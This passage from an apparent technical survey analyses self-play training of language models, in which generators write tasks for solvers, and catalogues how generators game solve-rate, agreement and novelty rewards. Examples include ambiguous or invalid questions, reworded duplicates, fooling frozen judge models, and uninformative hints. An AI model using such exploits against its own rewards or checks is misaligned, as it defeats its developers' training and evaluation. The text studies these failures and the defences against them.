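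Their diversity measure applies to the theorems on which the solver trains. Draw a theorem from the training distribution D and follow τ random links. Let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x, and let π(x) be the share of time that a very long random walk would spend there. Then

Div(D) = 1 / Σ [q(x)² / π(x)],

where the sum runs over all theorems. Diversity is high when the end points are spread widely. In a network of 1,000 theorems with equal numbers of links, π(x) is 1/1,000 everywhere. If the walks end evenly on 50 of the theorems, Div is 0.05. If they end evenly on 400, it is 0.4.

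Chen and Li prove that the enlarged set contains at least

a² × Div(D) / (largest value of π)

theorems, where a is the share of the training distribution that the solver can prove with probability p or more. With a = 0.9 and Div = 0.05, the example guarantees about 40 theorems. With Div = 0.4, it guarantees 324.

If every finite group of theorems has enough links to theorems outside it, a generator that follows random links is sufficient, and the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Diversity becomes a problem when theorems form dense clusters with few links between them. Suppose each cluster has 1,000 theorems, all linked to one another, and each theorem also has one link to each of four other clusters. A random step leaves the cluster only about 0.4% of the time. Chen and Li propose a generator that chooses among neighbouring theorems to maximise Div.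 In a regular network of this kind, it would leave the cluster about 80% of the time.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The system must start with theorems and their proofs. Training on a set of proved theorems must reliably produce a solver that can prove nearly all theorems of that kind. Linked theorems must be similarly difficult for every solver in the class, and the generator must be able to list every theorem linked to a given one. The exponential growth also requires an infinite, well-connected network of theorems.

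Chen and Li acknowledge that their generator doesn't adapt to the current solver and can't combine two theorems into a third. Their framework therefore describes the narrow result of gaming, but not how a solve-rate reward leads a generator to produce it. They report no experiments.

Choosing the links is probably the hardest part to put into practice. They are supposed to reflect how solvers perform, but a developer can't test every possible solver on every pair of theorems and would need a substitute, such as linking statements that differ by a small edit. Two long strings of alternatives could then be many edits apart even if the same easy proof worked for both, so a generator could raise its diversity score by writing more such statements.

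## Ambiguous tasks and unreliable answers

Lean can check every proof, but no such checker exists for mathematics questions written in ordinary words. Some systems therefore ask the solver the same question several times and treat its most common answer as correct. This can make an ambiguous question look moderately hard. For example, "Three numbers average 10 and the largest is 14. What is the smallest?" has no single answer, because the other two numbers add up to 16 and the smallest could be anything from 2 to 8. A solver might assume that the middle number equals the average and answer 6, or look for the lowest possible value and answer 2. If it does each half the time, its answers split much as they would on a clear question that it gets right half the time.

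An ambiguous question, unlike one about a coin flip, can stop earning the generator a reward, because a solver rewarded for agreement can learn to give the same answer, such as 6, every time. The generator then has to write new ambiguous questions, and the solver has learned a convention instead of any mathematics.

### Majority answers as labels

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train a generator and a solver that start as copies of the same language model, with no outside questions or answers. One round goes as follows:

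1. The generator writes mathematics questions, and the solver, with its weights frozen, answers each one ten times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label. If m is the share of answers that match it, the generator earns 1 − 2|m − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition.
3. After five training steps, the generator writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
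4. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The generator's reward is highest when exactly half of the solver's answers agree, whether or not the answer they agree on is correct. Suppose five of ten answers are the same wrong number, three are correct and two are other mistakes. The generator earns the maximum reward, the question passes the filter, and the solver's training then favours the wrong number over the right one.

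Huang and colleagues measured how often the labels were right by comparing them with answers from stronger models. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 42.6 on mathematics benchmarks before training.

| Round | Labels correct, judged by GPT-4o | Labels correct, judged by Gemini | Solver's benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
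| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two judges differ by 8 to 14 points, so the downward trend is more trustworthy than any single figure. Both columns also measure correctness against another model's answer, which makes little sense when a question has several defensible answers.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions. The solver from the first round matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of first-round questions but only 47% of third-round ones. A rise in ambiguous questions would also have lowered the match rate, because the solver and GPT-4o would more often have interpreted a question differently.

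The solver reached its best score when about half its labels were wrong, as judged by Gemini. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation in whole batches of questions instead of single ones, specifically in whether the errors in a batch have a shared component. Errors that push the weights in unrelated directions should largely cancel out. By this reasoning, a generator that keeps writing the same kind of flawed question would do more harm than one whose flaws vary.

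Huang and colleagues also argue that wrong labels aren't the main cause of the later decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were right. But the small model's score barely fell in the second round, from 27.4 to 27.2, and didn't drop clearly until the third, when it reached 25.1 with 51% of its labels right. The two models' tolerance for wrong labels therefore looks more similar than their peaks suggest.

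Labels got worse faster when the question generator and the solver shared one set of weights. Gemini judged 63.4% of the labels correct in the first round and 32.6% in the third, and the solver's score fell from the second round on. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

### Questions with no right answer

Giving a valid question the wrong label is a different problem from asking a question that has no right answer. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether R-Zero's questions were valid. The model rejected questions with ambiguous definitions, missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. In samples of 200 questions per round, the share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

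Huang and colleagues expected R-Zero's filter to remove many flawed questions, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. In the fifth round, however, a valid question was only about 60% as likely to pass as an invalid one, and only 27.6% of the questions that passed were valid. The filter rejects a question that spreads the solver's answers over ten different values. But a question with two natural readings splits the answers about evenly and passes, while a clear question that the solver answers consistently is rejected as too easy.

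Li and colleagues then tested whether the flaws did any harm. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The solver trained on the repaired set finished with an average of 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks. The one trained on the flawed set finished with 46.5, only slightly above the untrained model's 46.2. GPT-5.6-Sol may also have improved the questions in other ways, although Li and colleagues told it to keep the topic and change the difficulty as little as possible.

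This evidence doesn't prove that the generator's reward caused the flaws, because a model that attempts harder questions will make more mistakes in writing them under any reward. But a reward for split answers doesn't discourage those mistakes, and some of them increase the reward.

### Asking the solver to reject bad questions

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reply INVALID to flawed questions. This training uses GPT-5.6-Sol's judgments as the answer key and penalizes the solver for rejecting sound questions. During self-play, the solver judges each new question nine times. If more than half of the replies are INVALID, the generator receives a negative reward of ½ − u, where u is the share of INVALID replies. Otherwise it receives min(m, 1−m), if the question also passes a repetition check. After ten rounds, R-Quest's solver scored 5.75 points above the untrained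 model, while R-Zero's scored 11.57 points below it. Some of that difference may come from the repetition check.

*RISE* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses the same idea. The current solver also judges whether a question is acceptable, so that the generator can't earn a high reward just by confusing it. In both systems, the judge may miss the same flaws as the solver. An invalid question that goes unrecognised can still make the solver's answers disagree and earn the generator a high reward. A trained generator would be likely to find such questions.

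Adding more solvers may not help. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Selvendran and Zhang (2026) give R-Zero's generator an extra reward when three solvers disagree. Two of the solvers are copies of one model sampled with different amounts of randomness, and the third is a different model. Before the repetition penalty, the reward is min(m, 1−m) + 0.5D, where m is now calculated from all the solvers' answers together. D is 0 if all three solvers have the same most common answer, 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all differ.

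The generator can earn more for an ambiguous question than for a sound one. Suppose each solver gives the same answer every time it attempts a question. If only the weakest solver gets a sound question wrong, m is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.62. If a question has three natural readings and each solver chooses a different one, m is 1/3 and the reward is about 0.83.

In Selvendran and Zhang's single round of training, average disagreement, D, rose from 0.61 to 0.72. Their solver scored 1.3 points higher on competition mathematics than one trained on R-Zero's questions, and 0.6 points lower on easier word problems. Selvendran and Zhang don't report how many questions were valid, so disagreement could have risen because the questions were harder, more ambiguous or both.

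### Seven runs with and without a gate

Developers can keep bad tasks out of the training data instead of changing the reward. Pu and colleagues compared the two approaches on predicting the output of Python programs, using Qwen3-4B-Base as both generator and solver.

They repeated the experiments in the toy language mentioned earlier, which the model can't have learned in pretraining. The language is deterministic and has 15 operators and two whole-number variables.

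The solver was rewarded either for correctness (matching the interpreter's output) or for agreement (the share of its 16 answers to a question that matched the one being scored). The generator's reward was 1 minus the solve rate. In some runs, an attempt counted as a success if it matched the interpreter's output. In others, it had to match the output the generator had claimed, so the generator could earn the full reward by claiming a false output.

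The Python gate was the two-run check described earlier. In the small language, the gate rejected any expression that failed on at least one of 25 test inputs, for example by dividing by zero. The table gives final accuracy for seven of the eight possible combinations. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Gate | Generator scored against | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
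|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True outputs | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True outputs | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claims | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True outputs | Correctness | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claims | Correctness | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True outputs | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claims | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run that used the gate learned, while every run without it collapsed. Separate tests of writing code and of working out a program's input showed the same pattern.

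The gains in the small language are less certain. With 150 test questions, an accuracy of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a rise from 0.53 to 0.60 could be partly luck, but the fall to 0.18 is too large to be explained by chance.

### Two routes to collapse

Solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed by agreeing on wrong answers. Suppose a solver answers a question in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each answer's agreement reward is roughly its probability, so the average reward over attempts is about 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Only the first answer's reward is above average, so training makes that answer more likely whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for majority-vote rewards, under which the most likely answer's probability tends to 1.

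In Pu and colleagues' ungated Python runs, the average agreement reward exceeded true accuracy by about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. Nearly all 16 answers to a question were identical and wrong. With no differences between attempts, GRPO had nothing to learn from, so the solver could not improve.

One proposed fix is an exploration bonus, which keeps the solver's answers varied. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes how they rank by probability. Such exploration can keep the right answer among the samples, but it can't turn a minority answer into the majority answer.

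Agreement can also fail without a task generator. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on fixed sets of questions with rewards based on the models' own outputs. The training worked for Qwen models in mathematics and science, where their pretraining was strong, but not for Llama models.

The gate prevented false agreement without checking the solver's answers. This may be because correct predictions of a fixed output are all the same, while wrong ones tend to differ from each other, so the most common answer can be right even if most answers are wrong. When the output varies or the program crashes, there is no single correct output for the answers to converge on.

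Solvers rewarded for correctness collapsed in Python for a different reason. As described earlier, their training data filled with programs whose output changed between runs. This can't happen in the small language, where a valid expression always gives the same number. In that language, correctly graded solvers trained without the gate didn't collapse, but they didn't clearly learn anything either.

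### When a better-informed generator does harm

When Pu and colleagues removed the gate and rewarded the solver for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster with a generator scored against true outputs than with one scored against its own claims. They call this unexpected result the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

Their explanation is that a generator scored against true outputs writes cleaner, better-structured programs. A solver can easily give the same answer to a clean program every time, so it reaches full agreement sooner. The solver's reward does not require the agreed answer to be right, and the solver never receives the true outputs used to score the generator.

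This explanation seems incomplete, because the gate also supplies clean programs and the gated solver didn't collapse. Some of the harm presumably came from the bad programs that the gate would have removed. The results in the small language don't clearly support the paradox either, since the solver with the better-informed generator ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18. The experiments do show that giving the generator true answers is no substitute for giving them to the solver or for filtering the tasks.

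### How much a gate can leak

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues tested a gate that admitted every program that passed the check and, with probability ε, each program that failed. They used the agreement reward for the solver and scored the generator against its own claims.

At ε = 0.05, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy on predicting outputs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak, then fell to 0.004 at 40%, so tracking it alone would have given little warning.

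An average over several benchmarks hid the collapse for longer. At a 40% leak, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%. With a strict gate, the average reached 0.619, so comparing against a strict run would have exposed the problem at 40%.

These thresholds may not carry over to other systems, because the share of bad programs in the training data depends on how many of the generator's programs fail the check as well as on ε. When ε is 5%, about 5% of the admitted programs are bad if half of the generator's programs fail, and almost half are bad if 95% fail.

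The timing of the leak may matter too. In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but at step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 in the strict run. Surprisingly, the late leak did much more damage than the same leak from the start, though the difference may partly be variation between runs.

A leaky gate didn't relieve the late shortage of new tasks either. With the strict gate, under 1% of proposals entered the training data, and that share stayed flat for leaks of up to 20%. Pu and colleagues therefore attribute the shortage to a separate requirement that tasks be neither too easy nor too hard for the solver.

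### Does filtering matter more than reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on the filter and not on the reward. Their Python results support this, but they tested only two rewards for the solver and two versions of one formula for the generator. None of these penalised the generator for a program that failed the check. Wei and colleagues' bug-planting generator receives −1 for an invalid bug, and R-Quest uses a similar penalty alongside its filter. A penalty might partly substitute for the filter by making bad programs rarer, although some would still get through while the generator was learning.

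In the small language without the gate, solvers rewarded for correctness stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement fell well below it. More generally, each task seems to need a definite answer and something outside the solver that ties the solver's reward to that answer. The Python gate directly ensures that the answer is definite, and it may also help tie the reward to it by making the majority answer more likely to be right.

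A gate of this kind can prevent collapse, but even a perfect one doesn't check whether a task is worth solving, so it can still leave the solver practising useless problems. Lean's proof checker is at least as strict as Pu and colleagues' gate, yet Bailey and colleagues' generator still drifted into producing long strings of alternatives joined by "or".

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, tried to measure usefulness more directly in a coding loop modelled on Absolute Zero. They trained a model on the generated tasks and added up how much worse it predicted each piece of text when it first saw it than after training. The total is high for a predictable pattern that the model hasn't yet learned, and low for text it already predicts well or for pure noise, unless the model memorises the noise.

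This total fluctuated sharply from round to round, while the solver got worse and the generator's problems became less varied. The total should have risen each round if the tasks had kept offering something new. Liu and colleagues warn that the measure is new and that learnable patterns aren't always useful.

### Formal specifications as the check

Unit tests are the usual check for generated programming tasks, but they cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against a formal specification. The generator writes the specification, which states what inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. The solver writes a program and the supporting proof. If Verus accepts them, the program meets the specification for every allowed input.

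The generator in this system only follows a prompt. It receives 12 earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's recent success, and writes a new one at a requested level. This gave only loose control over difficulty. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at tasks meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at tasks meant to be hard.

The solver then trains only on programs that Verus accepts. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt by this system, by a version that trained on every program the solver wrote, and by one that trained only on the original problems.

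| Test set | Full system | Without checking solutions | Original problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 65.6% | 31.8% | 34.5% |
| MBPP | 25.3% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| HumanEval | 16.2% | 7.8% | 11.0% |

Without the check, the extra tasks brought essentially no benefit, and on HumanEval they seem to have done harm.

Verus can't check whether a specification is any good. A sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order also accepts a program that returns an empty list. If the conditions on the input contradict each other, no input is allowed and every program passes. Wilf and colleagues discarded about half of the specifications because they weren't well formed, but the check they used ignores the program's body and wouldn't catch either problem.

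Under majority voting, a vague question looks harder than it is because it splits the answers, whereas under formal verification a vague specification looks easier because it accepts more programs. A generator rewarded for difficulty would therefore have less reason to write vague specifications. It could still make tasks look hard by writing specifications that are awkward to prove. Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't complete the proof, so such a specification would lower the solve rate even if the program were simple.

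## Rewarding novelty

A generator can pass every check on individual tasks and still write the same task over and over. To prevent this, some designers add a reward for novelty, as in CompassPlay. A common way to define a task's novelty is its average distance from the k most similar tasks in a memory of earlier ones:

N(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_k are those nearest neighbours and d is a measure of distance.

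The formula leaves open the two most important choices, which are what d compares and what the memory contains. The problems 4,817 × 3,906 and 5,220 × 1,943 are far apart if d compares digits, but identical if it compares the method needed to solve them. If the memory holds only the current batch, a generator can earn the full novelty reward for repeating a task it wrote an hour ago.

### Novelty search in closed and open mazes

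Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that selects for new behaviour and ignores the goal. In one experiment, it evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. It measured how different two networks were only by where their robots ended up. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while an algorithm that selected the networks whose robots got closest to the exit succeeded in 3, because dead ends near the exit trapped it.

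The experimenters then removed two outer walls, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could now always reach somewhere new by wandering a little further into the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Selecting for closeness to the exit did no better, with 2 successes in 100 runs.

A large space of possible behaviours didn't cause this failure alone. In the closed maze, novelty search was about as fast when it compared robots by 200 positions along their paths as when it compared only their final positions. The experimenters suggest that this worked because evolution began with very simple networks, which can't produce arbitrary paths. A language model has no such limit, since it can easily change the names, numbers and story in a question.

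Dropping old entries from the memory is also riskier with a language model, which can return to an old question at any time. Novelty search still solved the closed maze in all 40 runs when its memory held only the latest 250 entries, perhaps because the evolving networks could no longer easily return to behaviours that had dropped out of the memory.

### The noisy TV

Some systems define novelty as surprise, meaning how badly a model predicts something. In a thought experiment called the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for surprise comes across a television showing static. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so it keeps earning reward by watching and has no reason to leave.

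Suppose the reward is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. For a random decimal digit, the best possible prediction gives each value a probability of 0.1, so the reward averages about 2.3. Further training can't lower that average, whereas the reward for a learnable pattern falls as the model learns it.

A bigger memory doesn't help, because each image of static differs from every earlier one. The designer has to measure distance in a way that treats all static as the same, or reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error.

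### R-Zero's penalty for shared wording

To penalize repetition in its reward, R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences that two texts share. Each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. If 32 of 128 questions fall into one group, each has a penalty of 0.25, while a question alone in its group has one below 0.01.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026), by a different team from the one behind R-Quest, tracked this penalty during training. The penalty fell steadily, suggesting more varied questions, even though the questions were becoming more similar to those from earlier rounds and the skills needed within each round were becoming more alike. The share of questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%.

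The exact percentages depend on a strict prompt, which told GPT-4o to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core technique and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. Some of the rise was to be expected, because the collection of earlier questions grew every round, giving each new question more chances to match one.

The paper describes two ways the penalty can fall while repetition rises. One is that the generator can reuse a question type that earned a high reward two rounds ago as if it were new, because the penalty covers only the current batch.

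The other way to game a novelty reward is to reword an existing question. Suppose one question describes a farm with chickens and rabbits that have 35 heads and 94 legs in total, and asks for the number of rabbits. A second describes a car park with 35 motorcycles and cars that have 94 wheels in total, and asks for the number of cars. The two questions share few words, but both require solving x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, and the answer to both is y = 12.

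Rewording questions can nearly eliminate the penalty. R-Quest (Li et al.) used GPT-5.6-Sol to sort 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth round by mathematical structure. Three types made up 59.5% of the sample, yet R-Zero's procedure split the largest type into 22 groups. If a type fills 30% of a batch, each of its questions should have a penalty of 0.30, but splitting the type into 22 equal groups reduces the penalty to 0.014.

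Some of the repetition must come from the short memory instead. As one example of rewording, the R-Diverse paper gives three questions about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" so that no two vowels are adjacent. Two of them share a run of 14 words and have a BLEU score of roughly 0.7, where 1 means identical. R-Zero would probably have grouped them if they had been in the same batch, but they came from different rounds.

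This fits the definition of gaming only if the reward led to the repetition. The R-Diverse experiments didn't include a generator trained without the penalty, so they don't show whether the penalty encouraged rewording or was too weak to prevent repetition that would have happened anyway.

### Comparing solution programs

R-Diverse changes both the distance and the memory. For each new question, it does the following:

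1. A code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates the question into a short Python program that solves it. The prompt tells the model to use neutral variable names and to list the question's numbers separately from the calculation.
2. A second model turns the program into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar programs close together. The similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical programs.
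3. The system compares the question with the rest of its batch and with a memory of questions from all earlier rounds. The memory includes only questions that passed R-Zero's filter for intermediate agreement.
4. The generator's reward is min(m, 1−m), as in R-Quest, where m is the share of answers that agree, minus a penalty for each comparison.

The memory penalty is

½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25).

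The highest similarity is used to detect copies of a single old question, and the average to detect questions that aren't copies but belong to a heavily used area. During training, 30% of the solver's questions come from the memory so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

These settings reduce the incentive to repeat a question but don't remove it. An exact copy of an old question has a highest similarity of 1, which lowers its reward by 0.25. If half of the solver's answers agree, the copy receives 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 before the other penalties, while an entirely new question on which 80% of the answers agree receives 0.2. Training usually makes the solver more consistent on questions it has seen, which lowers the reward for exact copies but may not lower it for versions with new numbers.

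### How much R-Diverse helped

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, which started at 42.58.

| Method | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 49.07 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | 50.68 | 52.59 |

The paper's headline comparison is between R-Diverse's score of 52.59 after five rounds of training and R-Zero's 49.07 after three, a gap of 3.5 points. When both methods train for the same number of rounds, R-Diverse leads by 1.6 points after three rounds and nearly 10 after five. R-Diverse therefore helped mainly by preventing the decline that R-Zero showed in later rounds. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse reached 56.46 after five rounds, while R-Zero peaked at 54.69 and then fell to 53.1.

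Li and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed. It scored 49.88 without the penalty for similarity to old questions, 50.50 without the comparison of programs, and 51.18 without old questions in the solver's training. If these scores are also from round five, each half of the remedy prevented most of the decline by itself.

Differences of one or two points may be partly noise. R-Diverse's score on AIME 2025, one of the seven benchmarks, rose from 6.25 to 16.04 between the third and fourth rounds, which alone raised the average by 1.4 points.

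Other teams' attempts to repeat the result disagree. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, got almost the same averages as the original over five training runs, 52.56 for R-Diverse and 48.94 for R-Zero. The R-Quest experiments by Li and colleagues gave 49.82 and 49.10, using each method's best round out of five. The untrained model scored 46.17 in those experiments rather than 42.58, so the evaluation settings must have differed, but that doesn't explain why R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero was so much smaller.

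Five rounds may also be too few to show whether the decline has stopped. Wang and colleagues ran both methods for 15 rounds and measured accuracy on MATH alone. R-Diverse peaked at 49.91 in round 8 and ended at 45.47, while R-Zero peaked at 48.74 in round 9 and ended at 44.32. R-Diverse was slightly more accurate throughout, but it peaked a round earlier than R-Zero and, like R-Zero, ended about 4.4 points below its peak.

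### Ways around the program comparison

The code-writing model and the embedding model have frozen weights, so a generator can learn their weaknesses. The generator gets a higher novelty score whenever the code-writing model writes an unfamiliar program for a familiar problem, even if the solver needs no new skill.

Small changes to a question could have this effect. A program can find the number of rabbits by solving two equations, by trying every number from 0 to 35, or by calculating (94 − 2 × 35)/2. The code-writing model always gives the same program for the same text, but it may use a different approach when the question is reworded. A generator could also add pointless steps, such as taking the remainder when the number of rabbits is divided by 7.

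A task generator could also earn the novelty reward by writing confusing questions. The code-writing model is prompted to guess what a flawed question meant and write a program for that, rather than object to the flaw. A sufficiently garbled question could therefore produce an almost arbitrary program, which would probably look new.

A novelty score would favour one fifth-round question in the R-Diverse paper because its concept is new, even though the question has no answer. The paper presents it as an example of growing sophistication. In the question, a positive integer n is "super-divisible" if, for every divisor d of n, the remainder when φ(n) is divided by d is prime, where φ(n) is the number of integers from 1 to n that share no factor with n other than 1. The task is to find the smallest super-divisible number with a further property. But 1 divides every integer, and dividing by 1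 always leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime, so no super-divisible number exists.

The program comparison can also treat different questions as similar. Many questions ask for the smallest integer that meets some condition, and a short program can often answer them by testing 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two such programs may look nearly identical even if solving the questions without a computer would take quite different ideas, so R-Diverse may penalise some useful questions.

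Li and colleagues don't test whether their generator exploited any of these weaknesses. Three of their five diversity measures use the same program vectors that the generator trains against, so those measures would improve even if it were gaming them. GPT-4o's judgments are better evidence because GPT-4o reads the questions themselves. The share of duplicates it found fell from 59% to 53% during R-Diverse's training. But GPT-4o compared each question only with the three earlier questions whose program vectors were closest. If a reworded copy had led to an unusual program, the original would probably not have been among those three.

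A direct test would be to reword old questions without changing the mathematics and check how often the program comparison matches them to the originals. Repeating the test on questions the generator wrote late in training, with people judging which are copies, would show whether training had made the comparison less reliable.

R-Quest uses a frozen copy of the original language model, rather than programs, to judge whether two questions have essentially the same mathematical setup and task. It compares each new question with eight others from the batch, and a single match sets the new question's difficulty reward to zero. If a share q of the batch is of the same type as a question, the probability that the question avoids a match is about (1−q)⁸, which is 43% for q = 0.1 and 6% for q = 0.3.

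This check strongly discourages a generator from concentrating on a few question types, but the comparison again covers only the current batch. A generator could write equal numbers of questions of the same 50 types in every round and pass about 85% of the time.

### Surprise relative to the previous round

Wang and colleagues measure novelty for a whole round of training at once. After each round, they take a small language model, Pythia-160M, and train it briefly on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how badly it predicts the next round's text. Let L(D) be the model's average loss per token (a word or part of a word) on a set of texts D, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. The information gain of round t is

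C_t = L(D_t) − L(D_{t−1}),

with both losses taken from the model trained on round t−1. If that model has a loss of 1.0 on the old round and 1.2 on the new one, C_t is 0.2. If the two rounds contain the same mix of text, C_t is zero.

In the main demonstration, Qwen3-4B-Base trained for 15 rounds. Its accuracy on MATH peaked at 42.99% in round 4 and fell to 28.93% by round 15. C_t reached zero in round 3, one round before the peak, and stayed near zero afterward. Reward variance, output entropy and two measures of wording diversity are more familiar statistics, but they fluctuated without giving a clear warning. The wording measures compare texts only within a round, so they can stay high even if every round repeats the previous one.

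The paper first describes this demonstration as a run of R-Zero. Later it calls the run "Vanilla", a plain loop without R-Zero's reward, and lists a separate R-Zero run that peaked in round 9. The demonstration is therefore probably not evidence about R-Zero. But the same pattern appeared in all six methods tested, including R-Zero and R-Diverse. In each, C_t fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

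Their system, ATRI, uses the measure in two ways. It stops training when C_t has been below that threshold for two rounds in a row. It also gives more weight to individual questions and answers whose surprise under the small model is above the previous round's average, and none to the rest.

| Version of ATRI | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Neither use | 50.18 |
| Weighting only | 51.27 |
| Stopping rule only | 52.49 |
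| Both | 53.55 |

The stopping rule accounts for more of the gain and is harder to game, because the generator earns nothing for keeping training going. But developers who have a set of questions with known answers can do slightly better by measuring accuracy directly. Across the six methods, stopping when accuracy on such a set stopped improving averaged 47.01% on MATH, compared with 46.32% for C_t and 39.01% for training to the end.

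### Random text and alternating rounds

Random text is hard to predict, so it can raise C_t without containing anything to learn. But C_t subtracts the loss on the previous round, so random text raises it only if the new round contains a higher proportion of random text than the previous one.

The weights on individual questions don't have this protection. Suppose 10% of the questions in every round contain random strings and have an average loss of 5, while the rest have a loss of 1. The overall average is 1.4, so each random question gets a weight of 3.6 and each ordinary question gets zero. This would happen in every round, even though C_t would be zero.

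Other parts of ATRI limit the damage. Surprise alone earns the generator nothing, because the weight only multiplies the difference between a question's ordinary reward and the batch average. The ordinary reward is R-Zero's reward for split answers, so a gibberish question that gets eight different answers earns only 0.25 out of 1. That is probably below average, in which case the large weight makes the generator less likely to write such questions. Questions that fail a format check earn zero, and ATRI keeps R-Zero's agreement filter.

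These guards wouldn't stop a generator from adding random details to a reasonable question. A word problem could give a town a random string of letters for a name. The solver's answers would still split evenly, and the strange name would raise the question's weight. The solver would practise a sound problem, but the weight would no longer reflect anything new about it.

Wang and colleagues checked whether C_t depended on the length or format of the text. With both controlled, the stopping rule chose the same round 93.1% of the time. They didn't test random text, and these controls wouldn't remove random names.

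The measure Liu and colleagues applied to their coding loop handles random text better because it counts only the loss that training removes. But its results depend on the model used, since a large model can learn patterns that a small one may be unable to distinguish from noise. In their tests, the amount of learnable information measured in the same tasks first rose with model size and then fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the largest models memorising the text.

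C_t also has a very short memory, because Pythia-160M restarts from its original weights each round and trains only on the latest round's text. If a generator alternated between two sets of questions, each round would differ from the one before, and C_t could stay positive indefinitely even though the solver had already seen both sets. R-Diverse's memory penalises this cycling. Training Pythia-160M on text from all earlier rounds would probably prevent it.

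### Penalties for expected exploits

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to tasks without a definite answer, such as writing or giving advice. The generator writes a request and a hint. The solver answers the request without the hint, and the generator's reward is how much less likely that answer becomes, on average per token, once the solver is given the hint. The idea is that a hint will change the solver's response most when the request is hard and the hint supplies information the solver lacked.

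They expected the generator to exploit this reward in two ways and added a penalty for each. A long hint might change the solver's response just by its length, so the first penalty subtracts 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond the first 200. A 400-character hint therefore loses 0.06, which is substantial because the average change was about 0.04 to 0.06 in the data they used to train the solver. The second penalty is for duplicate requests. Like R-Zero's, it groups requests by BLEU within a batch, so reworded requests and repeats from earlier batches can avoid it.

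Their main experiments all use the penalties, so they don't show whether either exploit would have occurred without them or how well the penalties prevent it.

The penalties also allow an easier exploit. The 17-character hint "Answer in French." would make almost any English answer very unlikely, but it contains no useful knowledge. The solver trains only on the half of the examples with the smallest changes, which would exclude such hints while they were rare. But the generator would still earn a high reward for them, and once they made up more than half of the examples, some would pass the filter.

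## Rewarding interestingness

A task can be new, moderately hard and learnable but still not worth learning. For example, an agent could practise sorting words by the third letter of their French translations, then by the fourth letter of their Danish ones. Each version would be new and the agent would improve at it, but few developers would want the skill. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) similarly argues that rewarding an agent for every new state it reaches works for learning a maze, but that in mathematics only some new states are interesting.

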